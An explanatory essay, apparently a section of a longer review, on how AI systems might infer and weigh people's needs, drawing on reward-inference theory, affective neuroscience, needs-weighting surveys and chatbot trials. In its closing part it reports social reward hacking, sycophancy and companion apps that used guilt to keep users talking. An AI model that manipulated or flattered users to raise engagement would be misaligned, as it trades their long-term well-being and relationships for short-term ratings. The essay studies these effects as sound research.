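Few people would take the second explanation seriously, because the reversal applies to his whole life. He would also have to hate food and eat it by mistake. Scientists often prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a computer can't rule out reversed explanations this way. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

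Preferring simpler explanations can even lead to the wrong answer. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the man's behaviour, and the planner that ignores rewards contains little else, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. A believable account must also specify when he is impulsive and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details. Their argument that a believable account is more complex is informal, however, and their proofs about the simple explanations hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

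Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does without knowing the reward function, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Yet the man's friends would probably guess correctly that he is worn out and can't put his phone down. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone, which they present as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

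Those assumptions can differ between societies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a young woman gives half her wages to her parents, one observer may see a value she holds and attribute the gift to her reward function, while another may see pressure she can't resist and attribute it to a flaw in her planner. A developer who builds in either reading makes a cultural judgement before the system has observed anyone.

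Asking people what they want helps, but it doesn't remove the need for an assumption. If the man says in the morning that he wishes he had gone to bed, his words are also behaviour, and they conflict with what he did the night before. Most people would believe the words, which is reasonable, but doing so assumes that his words show what he really wants better than his actions do. People's reports of their own values also change for trivial reasons, such as the order of the questions.

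The proof only rules out inference without assumptions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out precisely how far someone's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes wrong. A developer therefore needs assumptions that are close enough to the truth, and a theory of motivation is an obvious place to look for them.

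### Mammalian values as a starting hypothesis

A theory of motivation can help by making some reward functions more plausible than others before the system sees any behaviour. Consider two of the explanations for the man's scrolling: that he values the feed more than sleep, and that he values sleep more but is impulsive at night. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

odds after observing = odds before observing × how much better one explanation predicts the behaviour

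Both explanations predict the scrolling equally well, so the last factor is 1. If a theory of needs makes the impulsive explanation four times as likely as the other at the start, it will still be four times as likely after a thousand nights. The conclusion therefore depends on the theory, which is useful if the theory is right, but more nights of scrolling will not correct it if it is wrong.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose a theory for this role. They point out that a system using inverse reinforcement learning needs some rough idea of human values to begin with. A better starting idea would let it learn from fewer examples, and so do less harm while it was still learning. They suggest taking that idea from affective neuroscience, which studies the brain systems behind emotion. They rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven systems that humans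 share with other mammals:

| System | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploring, and looking for food, shelter or safety |
| Rage | Attacking a particular threat |
| Fear | Freezing, then often fleeing |
| Lust | Courtship and reproduction |
| Care | Tenderness towards offspring and loved ones |
| Panic/grief | Distress at separation, which drives animals back to others |
| Play | Light-hearted contests through which the young bond and learn |

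According to Panksepp and Biven, these systems lie mainly in old regions deep in the brain, below the cortex, which does most of the thinking. Species differ more in the cortex than in the deeper regions. Sarma and Hay conclude that human values combine mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They would start an AI system with the mammalian values and let it learn the rest from observation, including from books, films and the internet.

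In one of their examples, a household robot might work out that the family cat is nutritious and cook it, because nobody told it how the family felt about the cat. A system that began with a concept of care would be less likely to make that mistake. It would still have to learn from the people around it which animals they eat, since that varies, and people on a farm may treat an animal as a companion and later eat it.

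Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared foundation would make conflicts easier to resolve. In their example, two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one asks for Indian food while the other asks for Italian. The first wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, so both would be happy with Thai food. Borrowing terms from negotiation theory, Sarma and Hay call the requests for Indian and Italian food "positions" and the underlying wishes for spice and noodles "values." They suggest that many conflicts between cultures may be conflicts of position that a more capable AI system could settle.

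The example is sound within limits, and it resembles the distinction between needs and satisfiers. But the friends can agree because they want different things that happen to be compatible. Two stags that want the same mate fight because they share a motive. Finding a shared motive behind two positions may therefore reveal a deeper conflict.

Applying the seven systems to a particular person is also difficult. The man's scrolling looks like seeking, since he is exploring and keeps finding something new. If it is, the feed gives him what a mammal wants. He may also be lonely, in which case the panic/grief system is driving him towards other people and the feed is a poor substitute. The list includes both drives but doesn't show which one makes him scroll or whether videos satisfy it.

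### Objections to starting from emotions

Neuroscientists disagree about whether emotions come from inherited systems of this kind. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) acknowledge the dispute in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*. Panksepp and others trace emotions to programs that evolution has preserved, while Lisa Feldman Barrett and others argue that people largely construct emotions through social inference. Barrett also thinks that much of the older work draws questionable conclusions from studies of limited scope. If she is right, fear or grief may differ more between cultures than Panksepp's list suggests, and the list would be a weaker foundation for serving everyone.

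Sarma and his co-authors also worry that many published findings in psychology fail when other researchers repeat the experiments. They propose identifying the most foundational results and replicating them before anyone designs AI systems around them. This precaution is sensible because a system can't easily detect from people's behaviour that its starting theory was wrong.

The list also includes rage, which, like revenge, would be a bad target for an AI system. But a system that did not account for rage would misinterpret the behavior of a woman who shouts at her son and regrets it an hour later.

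A developer therefore needs to consider more drives when explaining behaviour than when choosing what a system should promote. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the developer must decide whether the mother's rage belongs in the reward function, as something she wants, or in the planner, as something that interferes with what she wants.

A later version of the proposal partly addresses this. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, again begin with the reward systems all mammals share, possibly adding curiosity and the acquisition of skills. They then list human elaborations such as family membership, storytelling and gift giving, and finally what people conclude when they deliberate about their own values. The last category can include the mother's regret. But the proposal gives no rule for when deliberation should overrule a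 drive.

### Maslow's gridworld

Lehman built a small simulation to show how badly things can go when a system infers what people need from how they spend their time. He called it Maslow's gridworld, after Maslow's hierarchy of needs. A single agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid, in which some cells meet one of Maslow's five needs. Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that falls by one point at every step.

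The agent follows fixed rules. It always works on the lowest unmet need in the hierarchy, starting with bodily needs. If it remembers no cell that meets this need, it explores. Otherwise it goes to the most attractive one, or the nearest of these if several are equally attractive. It stays there until the need is fully met or a lower need drops to zero.

Every cell that meets a need has a salience, which is how attractive the cell is to the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how quickly the cell fills the need. The agent chooses cells by salience alone. A cell with the normal replenishment rate of 1 adds seven points per step. The need usually loses one point per step, so it rises by six, and the agent can fill it from empty in about 17 steps.

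In what Lehman calls the supportive environment, the cells that attract the agent are also good for it. In the adversarial environment, he added cells for love and belonging that are highly attractive but fill the need slowly, to represent products such as social media feeds that companies design to hold people's attention. At a replenishment rate of 0.25, such a cell adds only 1.75 points per step, a net gain of 0.75. Filling the need from empty would take more than 130 steps, but hunger falls from 100 to zero in 100. The agent therefore has to leave for food before it has had enough company, and then it returns to the same cell.

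Lehman measured flourishing as how many of the agent's needs were met, on average. Flourishing was significantly lower in the adversarial environment, although the agent spent more time engaged, and it fell further as he reduced the replenishment rate. Anyone who inferred the agent's needs from its choices would have concluded that the new cells were very good for it.

He then let an algorithm redesign the environment, starting from supportive settings. The algorithm could change the number of cells of each kind, as well as the salience and replenishment rate of the extra belonging cells. It tried many variants, kept those that scored best and altered them again. When the score was engagement, flourishing also improved at first. Then the algorithm reached a design that scored higher on engagement, with many belonging cells that had high salience and very low replenishment. The grid also had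 plenty of food and safety cells, so the agent could refill quickly and return to the belonging cells, but few cells for self-actualisation.

When the algorithm optimised for flourishing, it produced belonging cells that were attractive and filled the need quickly. Engagement also rose, because the agent spent less time wandering. In a separate comparison using a shorter search, the agent met an average of 3.40 of its five needs in environments optimised for flourishing and 2.38 in those optimised for engagement.

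The simulation can't test Maslow's theory because Lehman gave the agent Maslow's needs in Maslow's order, then judged its life by the same needs. The order also makes the damage worse, because the agent won't look for esteem until it has met its need for belonging, so a single bad source of company blocks every higher need. Real people seem to benefit from respect or mastery even when other needs are unmet, so they might escape more easily. Lehman says he doesn't take the hierarchy to be literally true and wanted a simple example of a model richer than revealed preference.

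The gridworld supports the narrower claim that, even if a theory of needs were exactly right, a system that maximised time spent could make its users worse off wherever what attracts them can differ from what benefits them. Lehman could measure this difference because he had set the values for both himself. A company has good data on how attractive its product is but much poorer data on how well it meets anyone's needs.

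Lehman also tried judging the agent's needs from a written log of its activities. He gave a language model descriptions such as five hours of social media followed by a meal, and asked whether the person was growing and flourishing. The model distinguished the supportive environment from the adversarial one in all 15 runs of each. Then he added agents for whom social media worked well, as it might for someone who has found a group of fellow artists online. Their logs looked much like those of the unhappy users, and the model wrongly judged that they were doing badly.

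The system could tell the two kinds of users apart once it asked them, in a short conversation, how they felt about what they were doing. The test was easy because the users were also language models, instructed to describe social media as either harmful or enriching.

### Inferring needs from real conversations

Newer language models can read far more of what a person writes or says, and several groups have checked the models' conclusions against people's own answers. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about a typical day during the COVID-19 lockdown. Twelve models read the transcripts and estimated each speaker's score on a questionnaire by the psychologist Carol Ryff, which covers autonomy, relations with others, purpose and three other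 aspects of well-being.

The best statistically significant correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.44, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variance between speakers and is respectable for two minutes of speech. But all twelve models underestimated the scores on average. Loweimi and colleagues also report correlations of up to 0.8, but only after excluding the fifth or so of speakers whose scores a model had predicted worst, which can't be done in practice without already knowing the actual scores.

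More text doesn't necessarily help. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) used about 2.4 million private Instagram messages from the accounts of 80 American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts. Ten models read each participant's messages from a 30-day period and predicted that participant's answers to eight questionnaires. With the best method of finding relevant messages, the predictions correlated at 0.38 with how often the adolescents said they discussed mental health online, at 0.31 with discrimination and at 0.27 with bad experiences with peers. All three happen in messages, so a reader can see them.

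The correlation was 0.05 for a sense of belonging and −0.22 for social support, so the models could not tell who felt supported. This was because they assumed that when someone sent support, the adolescent felt it. In their written reasoning, they relied most on messages offering emotional support when judging support, and on expressions of affection when judging belonging. A method that found more relevant messages improved most predictions but made the estimates of support less accurate.

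Some predictions looked better than they were. Predicted scores for the tendency to compare oneself with others were 83% accurate on a measure of closeness, but their correlation with the real scores was −0.14. A model can come close to most people's real scores by predicting a score near the average for everyone, but those predictions can't identify who needs help.

The sample was small and the participants were at unusual risk, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. The pattern still suggests that psychological needs are hard to infer from behaviour. Relatedness is a feeling, and receiving kind messages doesn't prove that someone has it. A model that read the warm invitation on the lonely woman's phone from friends who want to see her might well infer that she has all the company she needs.

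Another approach is to judge the conversation instead of the person. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used a language model to read whole conversations between chatbots and simulated people seeking help, and to score how far each chatbot supported or frustrated autonomy, competence and relatedness on scales from 1 to 7. A developer could run this check cheaply on every new version of a product. But simulated users have no felt needs to compare the scores with, so the method could repeat the error that Ding and colleagues found, by crediting a chatbot for supportive words regardless of their effect.

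*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how people respond when a system shows them what it has inferred about them. Twenty participants chatted with a bot for a month, after which the system predicted their answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire and explained its view of them. The predictions matched participants' own answers moderately well, but tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. This error would matter most for users who strongly value inherited customs, because the system would mistake them for people who prefer to choose for themselves.

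Participants objected when the system read too much into a passing remark or missed something about their culture. Even so, 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding to mislead people. Their results also suggest that users may accept a mistaken account of themselves because it comes with a good explanation, even when the system isn't trying to mislead them. If the chatbot told the lonely woman that she had always valued her independence, and quoted three of her messages as evidence, she might believe it and stay at home.

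## Weighing needs and wants within one life

A chatbot that has correctly inferred someone's needs still can't advise her if it doesn't know which need matters more. For example, a nurse walks home after late shifts through streets where a man once robbed her. On a scale from 0 to 100, her safety is 20. She sees her friends fairly often, and her sense of belonging is 60. She has £80 a month to spare and asks the chatbot how to spend it. Taxis home would raise her safety by 5 points, and joining a choir would raise her belonging by the same amount.

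If both needs are on the list, both plans count as improvements and there is no reason to prefer either. The system must also have a rule about which need comes first, or weights that set how many points of one need equal a point of another. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, call this the "index problem" and note that economists have long seen it as a key obstacle to applying Sen's capability approach.

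### Three rules for choosing

Marginal utility is how much a person benefits from a little more of something, given how much she already has. It differs from how important the thing is overall. Water is essential to life, but someone who has just drunk a litre gains almost nothing from another glass.

The simplest rule gives each need a fixed weight and adds up the results:

total = a × safety + b × belonging

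Here a need's marginal utility equals its weight, however well the need is already met. With equal weights, the taxis and the choir tie. If belonging had a slightly larger weight, the system would recommend the choir even if the nurse's safety stood at 2 and her belonging at 92.

A sum with diminishing returns avoids this by making each extra point worth less than the one before. One common version uses logarithms:

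total = a × ln(safety) + b × ln(belonging)

The marginal utility of a need is now its weight divided by its level. With equal weights, a point adds three times as much utility at level 20 as at level 60, so the taxis are the better choice. The choir is better only if belonging has more than about 2.8 times the weight of safety.

Under strict priority, any need below some threshold comes before all needs above it. With a threshold of 50, the system recommends taxis no matter how much weight the nurse gives to belonging.

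| Rule | Gain from taxis (safety 20 to 25) | Gain from choir (belonging 60 to 65) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Logarithms, equal weights | 0.223 | 0.080 | Taxis |
| Logarithms, belonging weighted three times as much | 0.223 | 0.240 | Choir |
| Strict priority below 50 | Comes first | Has to wait | Taxis |

So the same nurse with the same needs gets different advice depending on a choice that no list of needs contains.

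The weighted sum is reasonable for small changes if the weights are the person's marginal utilities at her current levels. Benjamin and colleagues propose such an index for governments, who would have to measure the weights again as people's lives changed. Old weights can mislead badly after a large change. Suppose the logarithmic rule with equal weights is right for the nurse, and she moves to a quiet village where she knows nobody. Her safety rises from 20 to 80 and her belonging falls from 60 to 5. A weighted sum using her old marginal utilities, 1/20 and 1/60, rises by 2.1, but the logarithmic total falls by 1.1. If returns diminish, a fall in the weighted sum always means that she is worse off, but a rise may not mean that she is better off.

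Money seems to have diminishing returns. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption*, a proposal for comparing public policies, adds a person's health to the value of what she consumes, and its formula has a parameter, η, for how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Suppose a life is barely worth living on £1,000 a year, £10,000 buys a good standard of living, and η is 2. Going from £1,000 to £5,000 is then worth eight times as much as going from £5,000 to £10,000. The formula still depends on decision makers' judgement of what counts as a life barely worth living and what counts as a good standard of living.

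Other needs may not follow such a smooth curve. In *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions*, 800 older people in Flanders rated descriptions of lives on an 11-point scale. A monthly income of €2,700 instead of €1,500 raised their ratings by about 1.1 points, and income beyond that added little. For health, however, the largest gain came in the middle, from moderately severe problems to non-severe ones. Moving from severe to moderately severe problems added much less, whereas a logarithm would make that first step the most valuable.

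Logarithms also require a scale with a true zero. If the questionnaire had run from 100 to 200, the nurse's safety would go from 120 to 125 and her belonging from 160 to 165. The logarithmic gains would be 0.041 and 0.031, and a weight of 1.5 on belonging would be enough to reverse the advice, even though nothing about her life had changed.

Strict priority suits people who think, like Nussbaum, that plenty of one good can't make up for the lack of another. It is also sensible in emergencies, but it is too extreme as a general rule because it would allow the nurse's belonging to fall from 100 to 50 in exchange for one extra point of safety. It also doesn't determine which of two needs comes first when both are below the threshold, unless someone has ranked them. Tay and Diener found that people benefited from meeting one need largely regardless of whether they had met the others, which fits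 a sum better than a strict order.

All these rules assume that the nurse can compare safety with belonging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always make such comparisons, and *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions whether people have any common scale of value at all. If the nurse has no settled way to weigh the two needs against each other, any weighting a system calculates is partly invented.

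### What people say they would trade

Economists can use prices to weight the things people buy. A shopper who spends each pound where it does her the most good ends up valuing one more unit of each good in proportion to its price. Friendship has no price, so researchers have to ask people what they would give up for it.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between imaginary options that differed on a few of 136 "aspects" of well-being, such as health or a sense of purpose. The study described each difference only as slight, moderate or large, and did not ask people how much of each aspect they already had. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) did ask this of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for paid online tasks. The 3,358 people who passed the quality checks made over a million choices covering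 126 aspects. The main estimates use the 896 people who answered questions on every aspect, making about 640 choices each.

Respondents first rated three aspects of their own lives over the past year, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes to those aspects, starting from the ratings they had just given. Someone who had rated her family's happiness at 58 might see "+4 from 58 to 62" beside a 7-point rise in how far others honoured her culture and traditions. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points, and in almost every pair both were increases or both were decreases. The economists assumed that, apart from random error, people choose A over B when:

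marginal utility of A × change in A > marginal utility of B × change in B

If a mother can't decide between 2 points of her child's health and 8 points of her own sleep, she values a point of her child's health four times as much as a point of her own sleep.

Benjamin and colleagues set the average aspect at 1. Software then grouped the aspects by the meaning of their wording, and some of the groups came out as follows:

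| Group of aspects | Average marginal utility per point |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

Single aspects varied more in value. Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Most of the other leading aspects, which concerned family, money and health, were valued at 5 to 20 times the average. Life satisfaction, which many researchers treat as a summary of well-being, was valued at only about twice the average, and aspects related to status ranked lowest.

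The order is more believable than the exact numbers. No question offered more than eight points of one aspect for one point of another, so nobody turned down 60 points of an average aspect for one point of a child's health. The figure of 67 comes from combining many choices in a statistical model and depends on the model's assumptions about error.

Life satisfaction may also have scored low because of how the survey worked. Under the instructions, reproduced in Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues' *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (2026), each option changed one aspect of the respondent's life and left the rest as it was. If a woman's health, marriage and income all stay the same, four more points of life satisfaction amount to little more than a better opinion of her life. The result shows that people want more than a better opinion of their lives, but it doesn't show that satisfaction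 is a poor summary when the rest of life can change with it.

The low scores for justice and trust also need careful interpretation. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that altruistic concerns carry much less weight once people have to trade them against family and security. But for "public" aspects, respondents were told to consider only themselves and their loved ones. They imagined choosing between two copies of the Earth, both of which would continue to exist whichever one they moved to, so their answers could not show how much they cared about justice for strangers. In the 2012 study, when people voted on imaginary policies for the whole nation, political rights and help for the poor were among the aspects with the highest weights. An AI system that took its weights from personal choices would therefore be poorly suited to advising on public questions.

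The ten aspects with the highest marginal utilities all involve children, partners or other loved ones. Theories that list a person's own needs do not easily explain this. A man whose mother is dying can still feel close to her, and so meet his need for relatedness, but he most wants her to live. The survey measures what people would choose, and a parent might choose her child's health even if it greatly reduced her own well-being. The weights therefore reflect preferences, and a developer who used them to measure how well a user's own life was going would be confusing preferences with well-being.

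### Whether people admit what they want

Few people like to say that they would rather earn more than their neighbours than have a healthier spouse, so survey answers may understate some wants. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents whether someone would play down wanting each aspect of well-being because it might look bad. The answers explained 15% of the variation in marginal utilities between aspects. Removing that part left the ranking of aspects much the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings.

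The effect is large at the extremes, even though the figure is only 15 per cent. On the fitted line, the difference in respectability alone would make the most respectable aspect worth about 15 times as much as the least respectable. Part of that gap is probably genuine, since people can approve of caring about children's health and also care about it a great deal. In a revised abstract, Benjamin and colleagues therefore offer a range, from uncorrected estimates to ones that may correct too much.

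The choices were also hypothetical, and people who say they would give up status for health may not do it. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues mention that this could be an advantage, because hypothetical choices may capture the preferences people want to have, which some writers consider a better guide to welfare than behaviour. The man who scrolls through videos every night would probably choose sleep in a survey, so a system would still face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of deciding whether to believe his answer or his scrolling.

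A "point" of financial security may be a bigger change than a "point" of excitement, so the economists repeated the analysis using standard deviations, which measure a change by how far it moves someone relative to other respondents. The order of the aspects hardly changed, so the ranking is fairly secure. This doesn't show that one person's points equal another's. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* objects to averaging satisfaction scores for this reason, since a step from 6 to 7 may mean more to some people than to others.

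### Circumstances and taste

Two people can both rate "not being lonely" at 20 for different reasons. One has just moved to a town where she knows nobody. The other likes his own company and has let most of his friendships lapse. A system that used only their levels would treat them alike, though she would probably welcome an introduction to a walking club and he might find it a nuisance.

Benjamin and colleagues describe this as a difference between supply and demand. Supply is how easily a person can obtain an aspect of well-being with the money, time and energy she has. Demand is her taste for it. If people differ only in their circumstances, those who have the least of something should value another point of it most. If they differ only in taste, the people who care most about it will have worked to get more of it and will still want more than others do. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues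 (2024) call these patterns "scarcity drives desire" and "want breeds abundance" in slides for a conference talk.

For many aspects, including many related to health and money, people with lower levels valued an extra point more, which suggests that circumstances explain much of the difference in levels. To check this, the economists asked respondents whether people who don't care much about getting more of a given aspect already have plenty of it or simply don't value it. Where respondents thought taste mattered more, the link between having little and wanting more tended to be weaker or even reversed. The correlation was 0.41, so the explanation fits only loosely, and loneliness was among the five aspects it fitted worst.

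Distinguishing between what a user lacks because of an obstacle and what she lacks by preference helps an AI system decide what help to offer. If she can't afford medicine, the system should look for ways around that obstacle. It has no obstacle to remove when her life has little excitement because she prefers quiet evenings.

The survey can go wrong, though, for people who have stopped hoping. The hotel porter's circumstances may have shaped his taste for reading, since he never learned to read, but the survey would conclude only that he has little taste for it. A low marginal utility is good evidence of taste only if the person has had a real chance to find out what he is missing.

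### One set of weights for a country or group

In the 2025 survey, setting an AI system's weights by demographic group would have achieved very little within the United States. The only clear difference between men and women was that women put more weight on not feeling anxious. Income and education made no systematic difference. Older people valued their physical health more. But age hardly affected the weight people gave to calm, freedom from stress or time with loved ones, contrary to one well-known theory of ageing.

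A few priorities differed with people's situations and identities. Parents gave more weight to their children and family life, and Black respondents gave more to freedom from discrimination. Democrats gave more weight than Republicans to fair treatment of women, while Republicans and religious people gave more to having others honour their culture and traditions. Religious differences were sharper in the 2012 study, where a sense of purpose ranked 9th of 108 aspects among people who attended services at least monthly and 72nd among the rest.

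Individuals within each group differed far more. People agreed most about aspects such as happiness and life satisfaction, yet the estimates imply that roughly a third of respondents gave them less than half or more than twice the typical weight.

Countries with similar averages can therefore still contain a great deal of disagreement. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people give belonging the same weight as safety and the other half give it four times as much. The geometric mean, which the survey uses, is two in both countries, so comparing them would show no difference. Under the logarithmic rule, a system using that weight would advise everyone in the nurse's position to take taxis, because 2 × 0.080 is less than 0.223. But the half who give belonging four times the weight of safety would be better off choosing the choir.

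The survey can't show how much real countries differ, because all the respondents lived in the United States. They were also whiter and more educated than the country as a whole. Researchers drew up the 2012 list only from English-language sources, which they acknowledge introduces a cultural bias. People in other countries may have different average weights, or care about things that the lists leave out. A developer who applied the American weights in Indonesia would have no evidence that they fit, and even an Indonesian average might be as weak a guide to individuals as nationality is for most of Schwartz's values.

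Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues pooled their respondents to save money, but they advise governments against pooling and prefer to estimate weights separately for each person in a representative sample. An AI company can't ask every user 640 questions, but shorter questions look promising. When the 2025 team asked how much people would give up for more of each aspect, the average answers correlated at 0.93 with the marginal utilities, compared with 0.84 when they asked only how important each aspect was. Those figures compare averages across aspects, so they don't show that one quick question can measure an individual's weights.

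For most decisions, a system doesn't need to know all the weights. It can start from the rough assumption that family, health and money matter a great deal to most people, then ask about the one trade-off that will determine the decision. If the nurse says she would put up with the walk home for the sake of the choir, her answer is probably a better guide to her priorities than her age, sex and nationality combined. The system could still mention that two other singers drive home her way.

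## Whether attention to needs leaves AI users better off

A chatbot could accurately model its user's needs and how she ranks them without benefiting her. Conversations with it take up her time, and over months they can change what she wants and whom she turns to for help. Finding out whether she ends up better off requires tracking her well-being over time.

### Socioaffective alignment

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that people readily treat a talking machine as company. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and her colleagues expect people to form stronger attachments to systems that remember them and carry out tasks for them.

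Developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed, and use her feedback to check whether a system meets them. But over a long relationship, a chatbot may change what she wants, and her attachment to it may change how she rates its answers. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with someone's goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

The main danger they describe is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training on ratings can produce flattery. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. These tactics increased engagement.

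Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas and link each to one of the needs in self-determination theory:

| Dilemma | Need at stake | How it could arise for the lonely woman |
|---|---|---|
| Present self or future self | Competence | The chatbot can write her excuse, or help her get better at telling friends that she is tired |
| Self or system | Autonomy | After months of suggestions, she may not know whether her taste for quiet evenings is her own |
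| AI company or human company | Relatedness | The chatbot can comfort her tonight, but the habit may cost her friends |

The link to needs gives developers something to check besides ratings, but it doesn't resolve the dilemmas. For example, Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system might deliberately make its help less convenient so that people keep their own skills. Developers can't work out from a list of needs how much annoyance now is worth accepting for more competence later.

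Suppose a friend forgets the woman's birthday, and she tells a companion chatbot about it. It replies that it would never forget her birthday, that she deserves people who notice her, and that it would love to hear about the day she had hoped for. They talk for an hour. She feels cared for, and a questionnaire that night would show that her sense of relatedness had risen. But having told the story, she doesn't feel like telling it again. Talking to her friend, who might make excuses, seems harder than talking to the chatbot, so she doesn't call. The friend never learns that she was hurt, and over the next few months they speak less. The chatbot could instead have said that being forgotten hurts and asked whether her friend knew she was hurt, though she would probably have rated that reply lower.

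*Beyond Intrinsic Motivation* (Bennett and Mekler, 2024) describes METUX, a framework for designers that distinguishes between satisfying needs at the interface, in wider behaviour and in life. The first reply satisfied the woman's need for relatedness at the interface but made it harder to satisfy in her life. Enjoyment is not a reliable sign that a technology satisfies needs beyond the interface. Bennett and Mekler's own survey of 497 experiences with technology found a pattern of use that people pursued for its own sake but described as compulsive and unhealthy.

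Some evidence supports the middle steps of the birthday story. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 Americans discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which actively agreed with them, or a neutral one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort than those who talked to the neutral one did, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers did not check whether anyone then avoided talking to a friend, partner or relative about the problem.

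### Trials with users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest early trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused both changes.

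People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier (coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10), even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more.

The differences between the assigned versions were small. Voice users were less lonely than text users, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, with a coefficient of 0.03. Even these comparisons lose some of the benefit of random assignment, because the analysis adjusted for time spent, which depended on the version. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16.

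Two later trials help separate how much people liked a chatbot from how they were doing afterwards. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and tried to build a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks of short weekday conversations. In the longest of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot used it to discuss personal problems twelve times in three weeks.

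| Trial | Comparison | What users thought of the chatbot | How users were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking versions against colder ones | 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable out of 100, but no more helpful | No clear difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic version against neutral one | More understanding and more helpful | Less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 standard deviations), but no less time with other people |

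The relationship-seeking versions also lost much of their appeal, going from 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation to only 4 points more in the twentieth. Their users became sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having AI companions in the future. Across all versions, about 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Developers usually collect preferences in single conversations, when warmth is most attractive.

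Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to showing that preference and well-being can conflict. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best. Yet that style left people less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did. However, the people who chose between styles were not the same people who used a chatbot for three weeks. Satisfaction with social life was also an exploratory measure, and the sycophantic group's mood was no worse. The difference in satisfaction was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the neutral chatbot's user would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

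Using AI can also shape people's preferences, as *Constructive Alignment* argued. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a four-week trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT and concludes that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it.

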